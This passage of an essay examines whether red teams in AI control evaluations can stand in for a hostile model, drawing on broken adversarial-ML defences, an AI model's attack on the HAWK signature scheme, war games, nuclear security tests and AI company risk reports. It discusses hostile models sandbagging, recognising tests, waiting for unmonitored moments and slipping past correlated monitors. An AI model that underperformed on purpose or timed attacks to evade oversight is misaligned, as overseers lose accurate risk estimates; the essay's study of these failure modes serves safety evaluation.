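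To state the condition exactly, let *s(a)* be the share of attempts in which an attack *a* gets past the safeguards. Evaluators measure the left-hand side of this inequality, but the company's safety depends on the right-hand side:

$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{red team's attacks}} s(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\,\in\,\text{model's attacks}} s(a)$$

The red team needs to find only one attack that works at least as often as the model's best, and it can be a different attack from the model's. This gets harder as the blue team blocks the attacks that the red team finds, because those that remain are ones the red team missed. If the measured success rate falls from 10% to 1%, the safeguards may have improved that much, or the red team may have run out of ideas.

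A red team can fall short because it has too little skill, time or knowledge of the safeguards, or because it doesn't try hard enough. The people running the exercise can also forbid the attack that would have worked. Redwood Research's reasons for trusting the red team address concerns about time and knowledge well, but not those about skill, effort or the rules. Control evaluations are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from fields that have tested defences against imagined enemies for longer.

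### Image classifiers that passed their own tests

Machine learning researchers have tried for more than a decade to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, from images altered to fool them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at a leading conference that year. The developers of all nine said their defence would hold even against an attacker who could see inside the classifier. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits each paper had set for the attacker and broke six defences completely and one partly. With five of those seven defences, each used alone, the classifier labelled at most 5% of the attacked images correctly.

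The seven defences made the standard search for attacks fail without removing the attacks themselves. Athalye and colleagues left out two other defences whose developers had offered mathematical proofs of security, so their results do not count against the kind of argument Yudkowsky wants.

Developers soon tried the obvious remedy of tailoring their tests to their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that had faced tailored attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. They needed no new tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence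 without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The developers of 12 defences accepted the results, and those of the other did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences for variety, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period would have failed. They also say that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. Still, the result is discouraging for self-testing. These developers had the skill to publish at top conferences and knew more about their own defences than anyone else. They probably lacked a good reason to succeed, since a working attack would have undermined their own paper. Control evaluations improve on this by having a separate team carry out the attack.

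Testing has improved only in parts since then. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, complain that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour, and think the problem is worse for language models than it was for image classifiers. With image classifiers, a computer could search efficiently for the worst alteration to an image, and success could be measured by counting the wrong labels. With language models, human experts still often find better attacks than automated searches do, and it is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack by ordinary means, but see little improvement against the worst attacks. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped to break the earlier defences, so they know the subject well but are not neutral about it.

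A good attack can fail because of its implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers, on a scale where 100% means matching the best results from all the attacks combined. One attack scored 90.9% with one software library's implementation and 26% with another's. A developer who used the second library would have had a weak red team without knowing it.

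Tailoring an attack does not always improve it either. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI assistant reads. Generic attacks did better than tailored ones in eight of the 24 comparisons. Evaluators should therefore run both and report whichever succeeds more often.

Outsiders may also do less of this checking in future. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences in the earlier period. It predicts that few will do the same for language models, because attacking them takes much more time and computing power. If so, reports of broken defences could become rarer even if the defences had not improved.

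### What two years of expert review missed in HAWK

The reviewers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had no such conflict of interest. Digital signatures prove who a message or website comes from. HAWK's designers built it to withstand attacks by quantum computers and entered it in a public competition that NIST runs to choose new standards, where rival experts try to break each candidate. HAWK survived two rounds of review over two years.

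Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet.

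The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. Specialists had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a scheme could attack it, but they had not settled whether HAWK had one that could be found efficiently. The model found one, but nearly missed it. Several copies were working in parallel, and the first to look into the idea dismissed it as infeasible before a second made it work.

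HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) sees this as good news because the review process caught the flaw. That is fair, since the process is meant to find flaws before anyone depends on a scheme. But a company that approved its AI safeguards after two years of attacks by people, and then relied on them, might learn of a similar flaw from an accident.

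The HAWK case differs from a control evaluation. HAWK's full design was public, and the model had ample time and could check its ideas on a computer as it went. A hostile model inside a company might have to plan its attack without its overseers noticing and carry it out without rehearsing. Because of these differences, HAWK doesn't show that a model would beat a human red team in a control evaluation, but it does show that human experts' failure to find a flaw is now weak evidence that an AI model would fail too. A red team therefore needs strong AI models among its members, preferably at least as capable as the model it stands in for.

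### Attackers that do not try

AI attackers can underperform for reasons other than lack of skill. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model treated further progress as impossible and would not work on the problem. A researcher told it that models tend to assume this and so don't try. After that and a few more prompts, the model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempts would have recorded that the model couldn't improve the attack.

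The model seems to have misjudged the problem, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it was hiding its ability. But a hostile model would have a reason to hide it. If it attacks weakly in a test, the safeguards look strong, and the company may then give the model more access than it should.

This worry is greater if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. Such a model can behave better in a test than it would in real use, or hide an ability that might alarm its developers. This misleads everyone who relies on the results, including readers of AI safety reviews such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which have to draw on tests of what models can do and how they behave.

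Control evaluators avoid part of this problem by telling the model to attack. Researchers who want to know whether a model *would* misbehave need it to believe that the situation is real, or at least not to act differently because it suspects a test. A model that has been told to attack has no good behaviour to fake, and its knowing that the exercise is a test does no harm. But the researchers still need the model to do its best, and a hostile model that knows it is being tested can deliberately underperform.

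Control researchers give the model a ready-made plan and train it on the task, and both help. The red team can also give the attacker's role to a different model, which may have less reason to protect the one under test, although models with similar training may be reluctant in similar ways. The safest course is to try several attackers and count only the best result. Half-hearted effort then distorts the estimate only if every attacker holds back.

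Even with willing attackers, evaluators have to choose which attacks to run. A November 2026 case study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that this choice can make tests of monitors misleading.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A skilled and willing red team can still prove little if the organisers won't let it win. In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran a war game called Millennium Challenge to assess a new style of warfare, "Rapid Decisive Operations". The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports that more than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, with a mix of real and simulated forces. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

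Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the red force. Early in the game he launched a strike on 16 American ships, as OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* recounts. The organisers later restricted what his force could do, and he called the exercise "rigged". Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command's own review acknowledged limiting the red force's freedom so that the American side would win in the end. But a spokesman for the command said the game had properly validated all the major concepts it tested.

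The organisers had some good reasons for intervening. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer explained that they had constrained Van Riper in places to carry out particular parts of the experiment. Thousands of people would have learned little if the game had ended with the first battle. Other limits were unavoidable. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) mentions that Van Riper apparently wanted to use chemical weapons at one point, but could not because the target was a force of live troops.

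It was reasonable to continue the game, but not to treat an outcome the organisers had arranged as evidence that the concepts worked. Van Riper's notes, which the Pentagon has partly declassified as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), quote the official definition of success, which was that the experiment led the military to validate, refine, modify or revise the concept. By that definition, an early defeat for the American side would have been a good result.

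The Naval Institute compares the exercise with the war game that the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway. Several Japanese carriers sank in the game, which offended the senior officers who had planned the battle, so the umpires cancelled the sinkings. The Americans then sank Japanese carriers in the real battle.

AI companies will face the same temptation when a red team's success threatens to delay a product. Evaluators can guard against it by listing the forbidden attacks before the test and giving a reason for each. They can reasonably rule out an attack because the model would lack the access it needs, but not because the attack would end the exercise too soon. If the red team wins early, the blue team can repair the safeguards and start again, but the evaluators should publish both results.

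### An attacker whose strength the regulator sets

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides in advance what adversary nuclear plants must be able to defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. It tests plants with a skilled and knowledgeable red team. Inspectors study a plant's defences and, with help from serving members of the special forces, write scenarios aimed at its likely weak points. A mock force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor.

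The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results of 33 exercises in 2025, two of them at a site that processes nuclear fuel. The NRC judged the defence effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two (6%). No year since 2018 has had more than two ineffective exercises.

The plants used to do far worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security before the test. Even Edwin Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, agrees that performance has improved significantly since then. The improvement is probably real, because failures became rarer even though the NRC increased the number of attackers in 2003.

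These results apply only to the attackers that the NRC has specified. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC chose them after the attacks of September 11, 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) notes that they do not represent the largest possible attack. The NRC's own analysts dropped certain weapons from their proposals after the industry objected, although officials said they did so because of further analysis. The commissioners then left out two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use, after considering what private guards could reasonably defend against. GAO accepted that the commissioners could properly consider this, but criticised them for not stating their criteria.

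An AI company would make a similar mistake if it looked at what its safeguards could stop and then assumed that the model could do no more. Fixing the adversary's strength before a test makes sense because it keeps results comparable from year to year. But the company has to base that strength on evidence about the model and update it when the model improves.

GAO also found that information about the planned attack had leaked in one exercise its staff watched, which may have helped the guards.

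The NRC is now handing much of this work to the plants. Plants will help write the scenarios under the NRC's April decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026). After the current round of inspections ends in 2028, each plant will run its own exercise and the NRC will only observe. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that this would make the exercises more realistic, because the plants know their own facilities better than the NRC does. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, which Groom hopes will encourage both sides to focus on learning rather than on who won.

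Lyman notes that the industry made a similar proposal before the 2001 attacks. He thinks it gave plants too many chances to tilt the exercise in favour of their guards. Both he and Groom have a point, since a plant's staff know its weaknesses best but have the least to gain from exposing them. Dropping the labels is a bigger loss, because a control evaluation needs a failure rate and can't report one without them.

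A better arrangement would have insiders supply the knowledge while outsiders choose the attacks and score the results. David Rein's test of Anthropic's internal security roughly followed this arrangement.

### How to tell that a red team is strong enough

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives guidance for a related kind of test, in which the red team plays people who want to misuse an AI model. It requires that the testers have at least as much access and information as the people they represent. The testers can also choose the easiest requests from a set, submit as many answers as they like within a rate limit, and see a score for each answer.

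Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might work much harder than the testers do. For example, the testers could know everything about the safeguards or face a deliberately weakened version of them. The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

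Control evaluators can adopt all of this, and it makes up well for a lack of time or knowledge. But it cannot ensure that a team will think of an attack beyond its abilities, so evaluators also need evidence about the team itself.

Evaluators can begin with easy checks like those that Athalye and colleagues suggest for attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who can alter an image without limit should always succeed, and one who knows more about the defence should do at least as well as one who knows less. If either condition fails, something is wrong with the attack. Similarly, the red team in a control evaluation should succeed almost every time when the safeguards are switched off, and should not do worse when it learns more about them. These checks can show that a red team is too weak, but not that it is strong enough.

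A referee could also plant flaws in the safeguards without telling the red team, and count how many the team finds. This would be useful because, as Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a test's value depends on how well it distinguishes between competing hypotheses, regardless of how often its attacks succeed. Suppose two red teams each examine a set of safeguards and find no serious flaw. If the first team finds such flaws 90% of the time when they exist, its result cuts the odds that there is one by 90%, whereas if the second team finds them only 30% of the time, its result cuts the odds by just 30%. Planting flaws lets the referee estimate these percentages, but only for the kinds of flaw the referee could invent.

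Two red teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are found by both. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about 60% of all the flaws. That makes about 25 in total, of which the teams have found 23. If only three flaws were found by both, the estimated total would rise to about 100, of which the teams would have found 32. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, as the experts who reviewed HAWK apparently did.

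The most direct test is to have the model compete with the red team. Evaluators would train the model to attack, give it the same information as the red team, push it to keep trying, and compare the best attack from each side. If the model's attack works more often, they should use its success rate in place of the red team's. If the red team's attack works much more often against several different sets of safeguards, that is good evidence that the red team can stand in for the model, unless the model was holding back.

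When a more capable model becomes available, evaluators can have it attack the same safeguards and look for signs that the earlier red team was too weak. If new models regularly break safeguards that earlier red teams had passed, using attacks that the older models could have carried out, then those teams were too weak. Evaluators could also use these results to judge roughly how much to raise the next team's estimate.

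## How cautious the risk estimates can be made

A company can make the risk estimate from a control evaluation more cautious in four ways. It can assume that the model is hostile, and that it is more capable than tests have shown. It can report the highest attack success rate that is plausible given its results, which will be higher than the rate it observed. It can also add a margin to allow for differences between the test and real work. Researchers call an estimate that errs on the high side in any of these ways conservative.

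Caution about motives is the simplest kind, because the worst possible assumption is that the model is certainly hostile. For the other three kinds, someone has to decide how much caution is enough.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a red team's attack fails in all 300 trials. The observed success rate is zero, but an attack that really worked 1% of the time would also fail 300 times in a row in about 5% of tests, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%. With *n* clean trials, the upper bound *p* is the solution of

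$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claimed rate of one in a million, evaluators would need about three million clean trials. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more trials, but each tenfold cut in the claimed rate requires ten times as many. A single successful attack in the 300 trials would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

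Even a one-in-a-million risk per opportunity may be too high. If a model had a million independent opportunities, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

These calculations require the trials to be independent samples of the situations the model will meet in use, but a hostile model can choose when to attack. It can wait for a situation that never came up in the test, and then even three million clean trials are no evidence of what it will do. It can also exploit a weakness that random sampling would probably miss. If one task in 1,000 has a hole in its safeguards, a random sample of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of containing no such task. A model that recognised the hole could behave well until such a task arrived, then attack and succeed every time.

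Evaluators can recover some independence by fixing the attack before testing it. The red team writes a plan, and the model tries it on 300 randomly chosen tasks. If it fails on all of them, the 1% bound applies to that plan on tasks of that kind. If the red team tries 20 plans and each fails on all 300 tasks, the bound on the most effective plan is about 2%, because any of the 20 could have failed every time by chance.

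Repeating an attack does little to show that the red team has covered the possible attacks. If 300 trials consist of ten attacks with 30 repeats each, and the repeats always give the same result, the evaluators have effectively run ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

More trials also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest correcting a measured risk below 1% to a true risk of 5% to 20%. That correction is much larger than the statistical one, and running the same test a million times would not reduce it.

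### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers often test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A model's answers are partly random, so a query that gets a safe answer on one try might get a harmful one on another. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of the harmful answer, even when it is tiny, and call it the query's elicitation probability. They then study how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries rises.

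They found that the growth often follows a regular pattern. If *p* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, then

$$-\ln(-\ln p) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

where α and β are constants. In practice they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros in the odds:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | How the developer knows |
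|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who read one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to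 all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

This improves on counting failures, but a forecast that is too low a third of the time still needs a safety margin. In most comparisons, the largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated were about 1,000 times as large as the test sets, a far smaller gap than the one between a test and billions of queries. They also assumed that queries in deployment would resemble those in the test and that the people sending them would not adapt. The method is therefore better suited to estimating the risk from accidents, or from many users who each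 attempt misuse, than the risk from a hostile model that chooses when to misbehave.

Jones and colleagues compare forecasting with deliberately searching for failures, which is closer to red teaming. A search can find failures so rare that they would never happen in use, and it can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A company can use both methods, since they go wrong for different reasons.

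### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI assessed the abilities of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, cautiously before releasing it. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as they feared an attacker would. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests.

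The retrained models still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues handled their uncertainty in a way control evaluators can learn from. They estimated by experiment how much ability further training would add. They could instead have tested the ordinary model and multiplied its score by a safety factor, but any such factor would have been a guess.

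The "worst case" in the study is only the worst that OpenAI's staff could produce in 2025. Attackers may later find better training methods, and the company cannot recall the model if they do. The comparison with other open-weight models also has a weakness as a general policy, because if every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow a great deal without any single release looking reckless.

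### What stacked caution costs

A little caution at each step can add up to a lot. Take a risk that is the product of three factors, such as the chance that a model attacks, the chance that the attack gets past the safeguards, and the chance that nobody can repair the damage. If the best estimate for each is 0.1, the risk is 0.001. If a careful analyst raises each factor to 0.3, the risk becomes

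$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

which is 27 times as high.

Whether this is excessive depends on how the errors in the three factors are related. Suppose the analyst chose 0.3 for each factor because the true value has only a 5% chance of being higher. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true risk has a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.0067 and only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding 0.027, so an analyst who wanted 95% confidence ends up with about 99.8%. But if a single mistake would make all three estimates too low, 0.027 is the correct 95% figure. An analyst who multiplies cautious factors should therefore first check whether one mistake could affect them all.

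Overstating a risk does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. Consider a project whose risk is probably about 0.1% but is cautiously estimated at 2.7%. A company that tolerates a 3% risk can still go ahead, knowing that the real risk is probably well below its limit. A company with a 1% limit will stop the project. That may be worthwhile if the harm would be irreversible, but the company should know that it is stopping because the estimate is cautious.

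People misdirect their effort when they compare risk estimates made with different amounts of caution. Suppose a company's best estimates are 0.1% for scheming and 1% for disastrous honest mistakes. If it reports the first as 2.7% to be cautious and leaves the second at 1%, it will work on scheming first, even though it believes mistakes are ten times as likely. It could still have a good reason to study scheming, for example if a small experiment might show whether 0.1% or 2.7% is closer to the truth. It can avoid the confusion by giving both a best estimate and a cautious estimate for each risk.

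Staff may also come to ignore a correct official estimate if every earlier one has turned out to be far too high.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look much too small, as it would for Coral's seven keys. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) considers ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. If the measures always fail together, the risk is 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Even a 1% chance of something defeating all ten at once would raise the risk to at least 1%.

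Dung and Mai looked for such conditions in seven methods of making AI safer. They listed seven ways a method might fail, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour, or a sudden jump in ability. By their count, training a model on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven. Training a model on another AI's ratings and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers are each vulnerable to six. These three methods are also among the cheapest, so companies have a good reason to combine them, but they will gain less protection than they might expect because the methods can fail in the same ways.

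Two other methods, debate and representation engineering, have far fewer weaknesses in common. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only weakness on Dung and Mai's list that both methods clearly share is that a model may apply the wrong lesson from its training in new situations. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

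The counts are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table shows no vulnerability to deception or collusion for one method, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also left out control measures, which they consider promising because they work differently from training. Control measures can still share weaknesses with each other. For instance, two monitors built from the same model may overlook the same attack.

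Evaluators can measure this overlap by attacking all the safeguards at once, but that takes many trials. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 should get past both, and supporting that figure directly would take about 30,000 trials in which no attack gets past both. Evaluators need fewer trials if they collect attacks that have already beaten the first safeguard and try them on the second. If the second still stops 99% of them, one in 10,000 is a reasonable estimate, but if it stops only half, the real figure is one in 200.

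### From estimates to safety cases

A safety case sets out the argument connecting a risk estimate to the evidence, and the estimate is only as good as that argument. In 2024, Mikita Balesni and colleagues proposed an early framework in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. Developers could use it to make three main arguments: that a model cannot scheme, that it cannot do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would stop it if it tried. Evidence that the model had good aims could support any of them. Balesni and colleagues warned that nobody had yet firmly established many of the assumptions these arguments needed.

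Anthropic has since published a series of risk reports that mix these arguments. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that the conclusion would cover future models within a stated range.

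In February 2026, Anthropic gave nearly the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6, which its staff were using heavily. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally clear but that some parts needed more analysis.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also assessed the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development, and rated it very low. METR (2026) was more critical of this assessment, concluding in May that the report did not adequately support the rating. The rating could still be correct, but a safety case is supposed to justify its conclusion.

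Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. The third is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, two indicating that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

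Several weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are at least partly independent. Four independent findings that each halved the odds of misalignment would together cut the odds to one sixteenth, whereas four forms of the same finding would only halve them.

Anthropic's findings are not fully independent, because they depend heavily on the first of the eight claims, that models probably lack strong abilities to secretly undermine oversight. If a model can't hide bad behaviour, then not having seen any is good evidence that there is little of it. If it can, several lines of evidence become weaker together. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

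This approach is less cautious about motives than a control evaluation. Anthropic estimates how likely the model is to be hostile, and argues that the chance is low. It also argues that Anthropic would probably stop much of the harm a hostile model attempted. This gives a more realistic picture of the total risk, but the estimate then depends on evidence about motives that a deceptive model could fake.

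In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

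Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' reasoning matters more than the agreement about the rating. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model needs a new safety case, but a case based on safeguards that would stop a hostile model might still hold for a somewhat more capable one.

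METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, and also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is a form of caution because it should prompt action before the danger arrives, and it loses much of its value if a company recognises late that its models have crossed it.

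Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for a related assessment that METR published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said was to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, but readers have to take METR's word for how well the evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

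### Whether anyone can confirm that a system is secure

Even with full access, reviewers face a limit that Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research described for computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, because the next attack might work.

Herley also concludes that a break-in can show people that their precautions were not enough, but no similar event can show them that a precaution was unnecessary, since they would have to show that the system was secure without it. He compares the result to a ratchet, because new attacks, and even imagined ones, give people reasons to add precautions, while nothing gives them a reason to remove any.

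Password advice shows how precautions can accumulate without anyone having to justify the total burden. Experts give people two sensible-sounding rules, to choose strong, random passwords and never to use one twice. Herley calculated in a 2016 talk what these rules would require of somebody with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each. That person would have to memorise 4,000 bits for the passwords and another 524 to remember which belonged to which account, about as much as learning 1,361 digits of pi.

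Bruce Schneier drew attention to Herley's paper in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), and he is also one of Herley's examples. In June 2009 he agreed with a proposal to stop hiding passwords as people type them. A week later, after a fierce argument online, he wrote that he had probably been wrong. Herley asks why such a simple question is so hard to settle.

A control evaluation tests a narrower claim than "this system is secure". The claim might be that the safeguards stop at least 99% of this red team's attacks on tasks of this kind. Testers could show that this is false, and 300 trials without a successful attack would give it ordinary statistical support. In that sense, Herley's argument does not apply to a bounded claim.

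However, it escapes by not mentioning any other attacker. To use the result, a company must also claim that the model cannot find an attack that works much better than the red team's. This claim covers every attack open to the model, so no observation can confirm it. Testers can only try to refute it, for instance by letting a stronger model attack. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating security claims this way, following the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientific theories and even mathematical theorems improve through attempts to find counterexamples.

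A mathematical proof does not remove the limit either. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers had formally proved that information could move through its storage channels only as its security policy allowed. Five years later, the Spectre flaw in processors made it possible to violate that property, because the proof relied on a description of the computer that left out what the processor was really doing. Since the researchers had stated their claim precisely, it was easier to see which assumption needed repair.

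Control evaluations can also counter Herley's ratchet, because evaluators can switch off one safeguard and see whether attacks succeed more often. If the success rate stays at 1% against several strong red teams, the company has a reason to drop that safeguard and spend the money elsewhere. Someone can always imagine an attack that only the discarded safeguard would have stopped, but they would have to explain why guarding against it is worth the cost.

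### What would justify more confidence

Companies could start by putting numbers on their conclusions. Readers may take "very low" to mean one in 100 or one in a million, and they can't tell how much worse "low" is. A best estimate with a cautious upper limit would show what the company believes and how unsure it is.

Companies can check their predictions about smaller events, though they can't wait for catastrophes to check their estimates of catastrophic risk. A company might predict how often its agents will get past a first safeguard over the next three months, and then count. If it makes 20 separate predictions with 95% upper limits, the true figure should exceed the limit about once. If that happens six times, the company's limits are almost certainly too low, and its estimates of rarer dangers deserve less trust too. Jones and colleagues suggest something similar for their forecasts,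 which developers could update as real queries come in.

It would also help to say in advance what evidence would change the conclusion. One of Anthropic's 2026 risk assessments has a section on this, and the company raised its rating after the summer's incidents. A longer record of such changes would show whether the ratings follow the evidence or mostly events that are already widely known.

Outside reviewers need enough access to reach their own conclusions, and permission to publish the most important evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies will sometimes agree to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR says they removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out.

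The strongest new evidence would be a safety case that did not depend on the model's abilities being limited. If a company's safeguards for an older model held against attacks by its newest model, the company would have a reason to trust those safeguards with the older model, even if it had underestimated the older model's abilities.

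## Whether looking for flaws crowds out building

People who complain that AI safety favours critics usually claim that critics gain more status than builders, that criticism takes people and money away from building, and that little improves after someone finds a flaw. Each claim could be true without the others. Criticism crowds out building only if people would have built more had they spent less time looking for flaws.

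### Who gains status

Some people in effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety, say that critics have the safest position in their community. They argue that critics get credit for each visible objection, while nobody counts the projects that people drop or never start because they expect to be attacked. They add that a high-status critic can easily stop a newcomer's project but not an established one.

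Others in the movement disagree. One said that all the most prestigious people they could think of had earned their prestige by doing things. Another pointed out that most criticism appears on online forums and most building happens elsewhere, so people who judge the movement by its forums will overestimate how critical it is.

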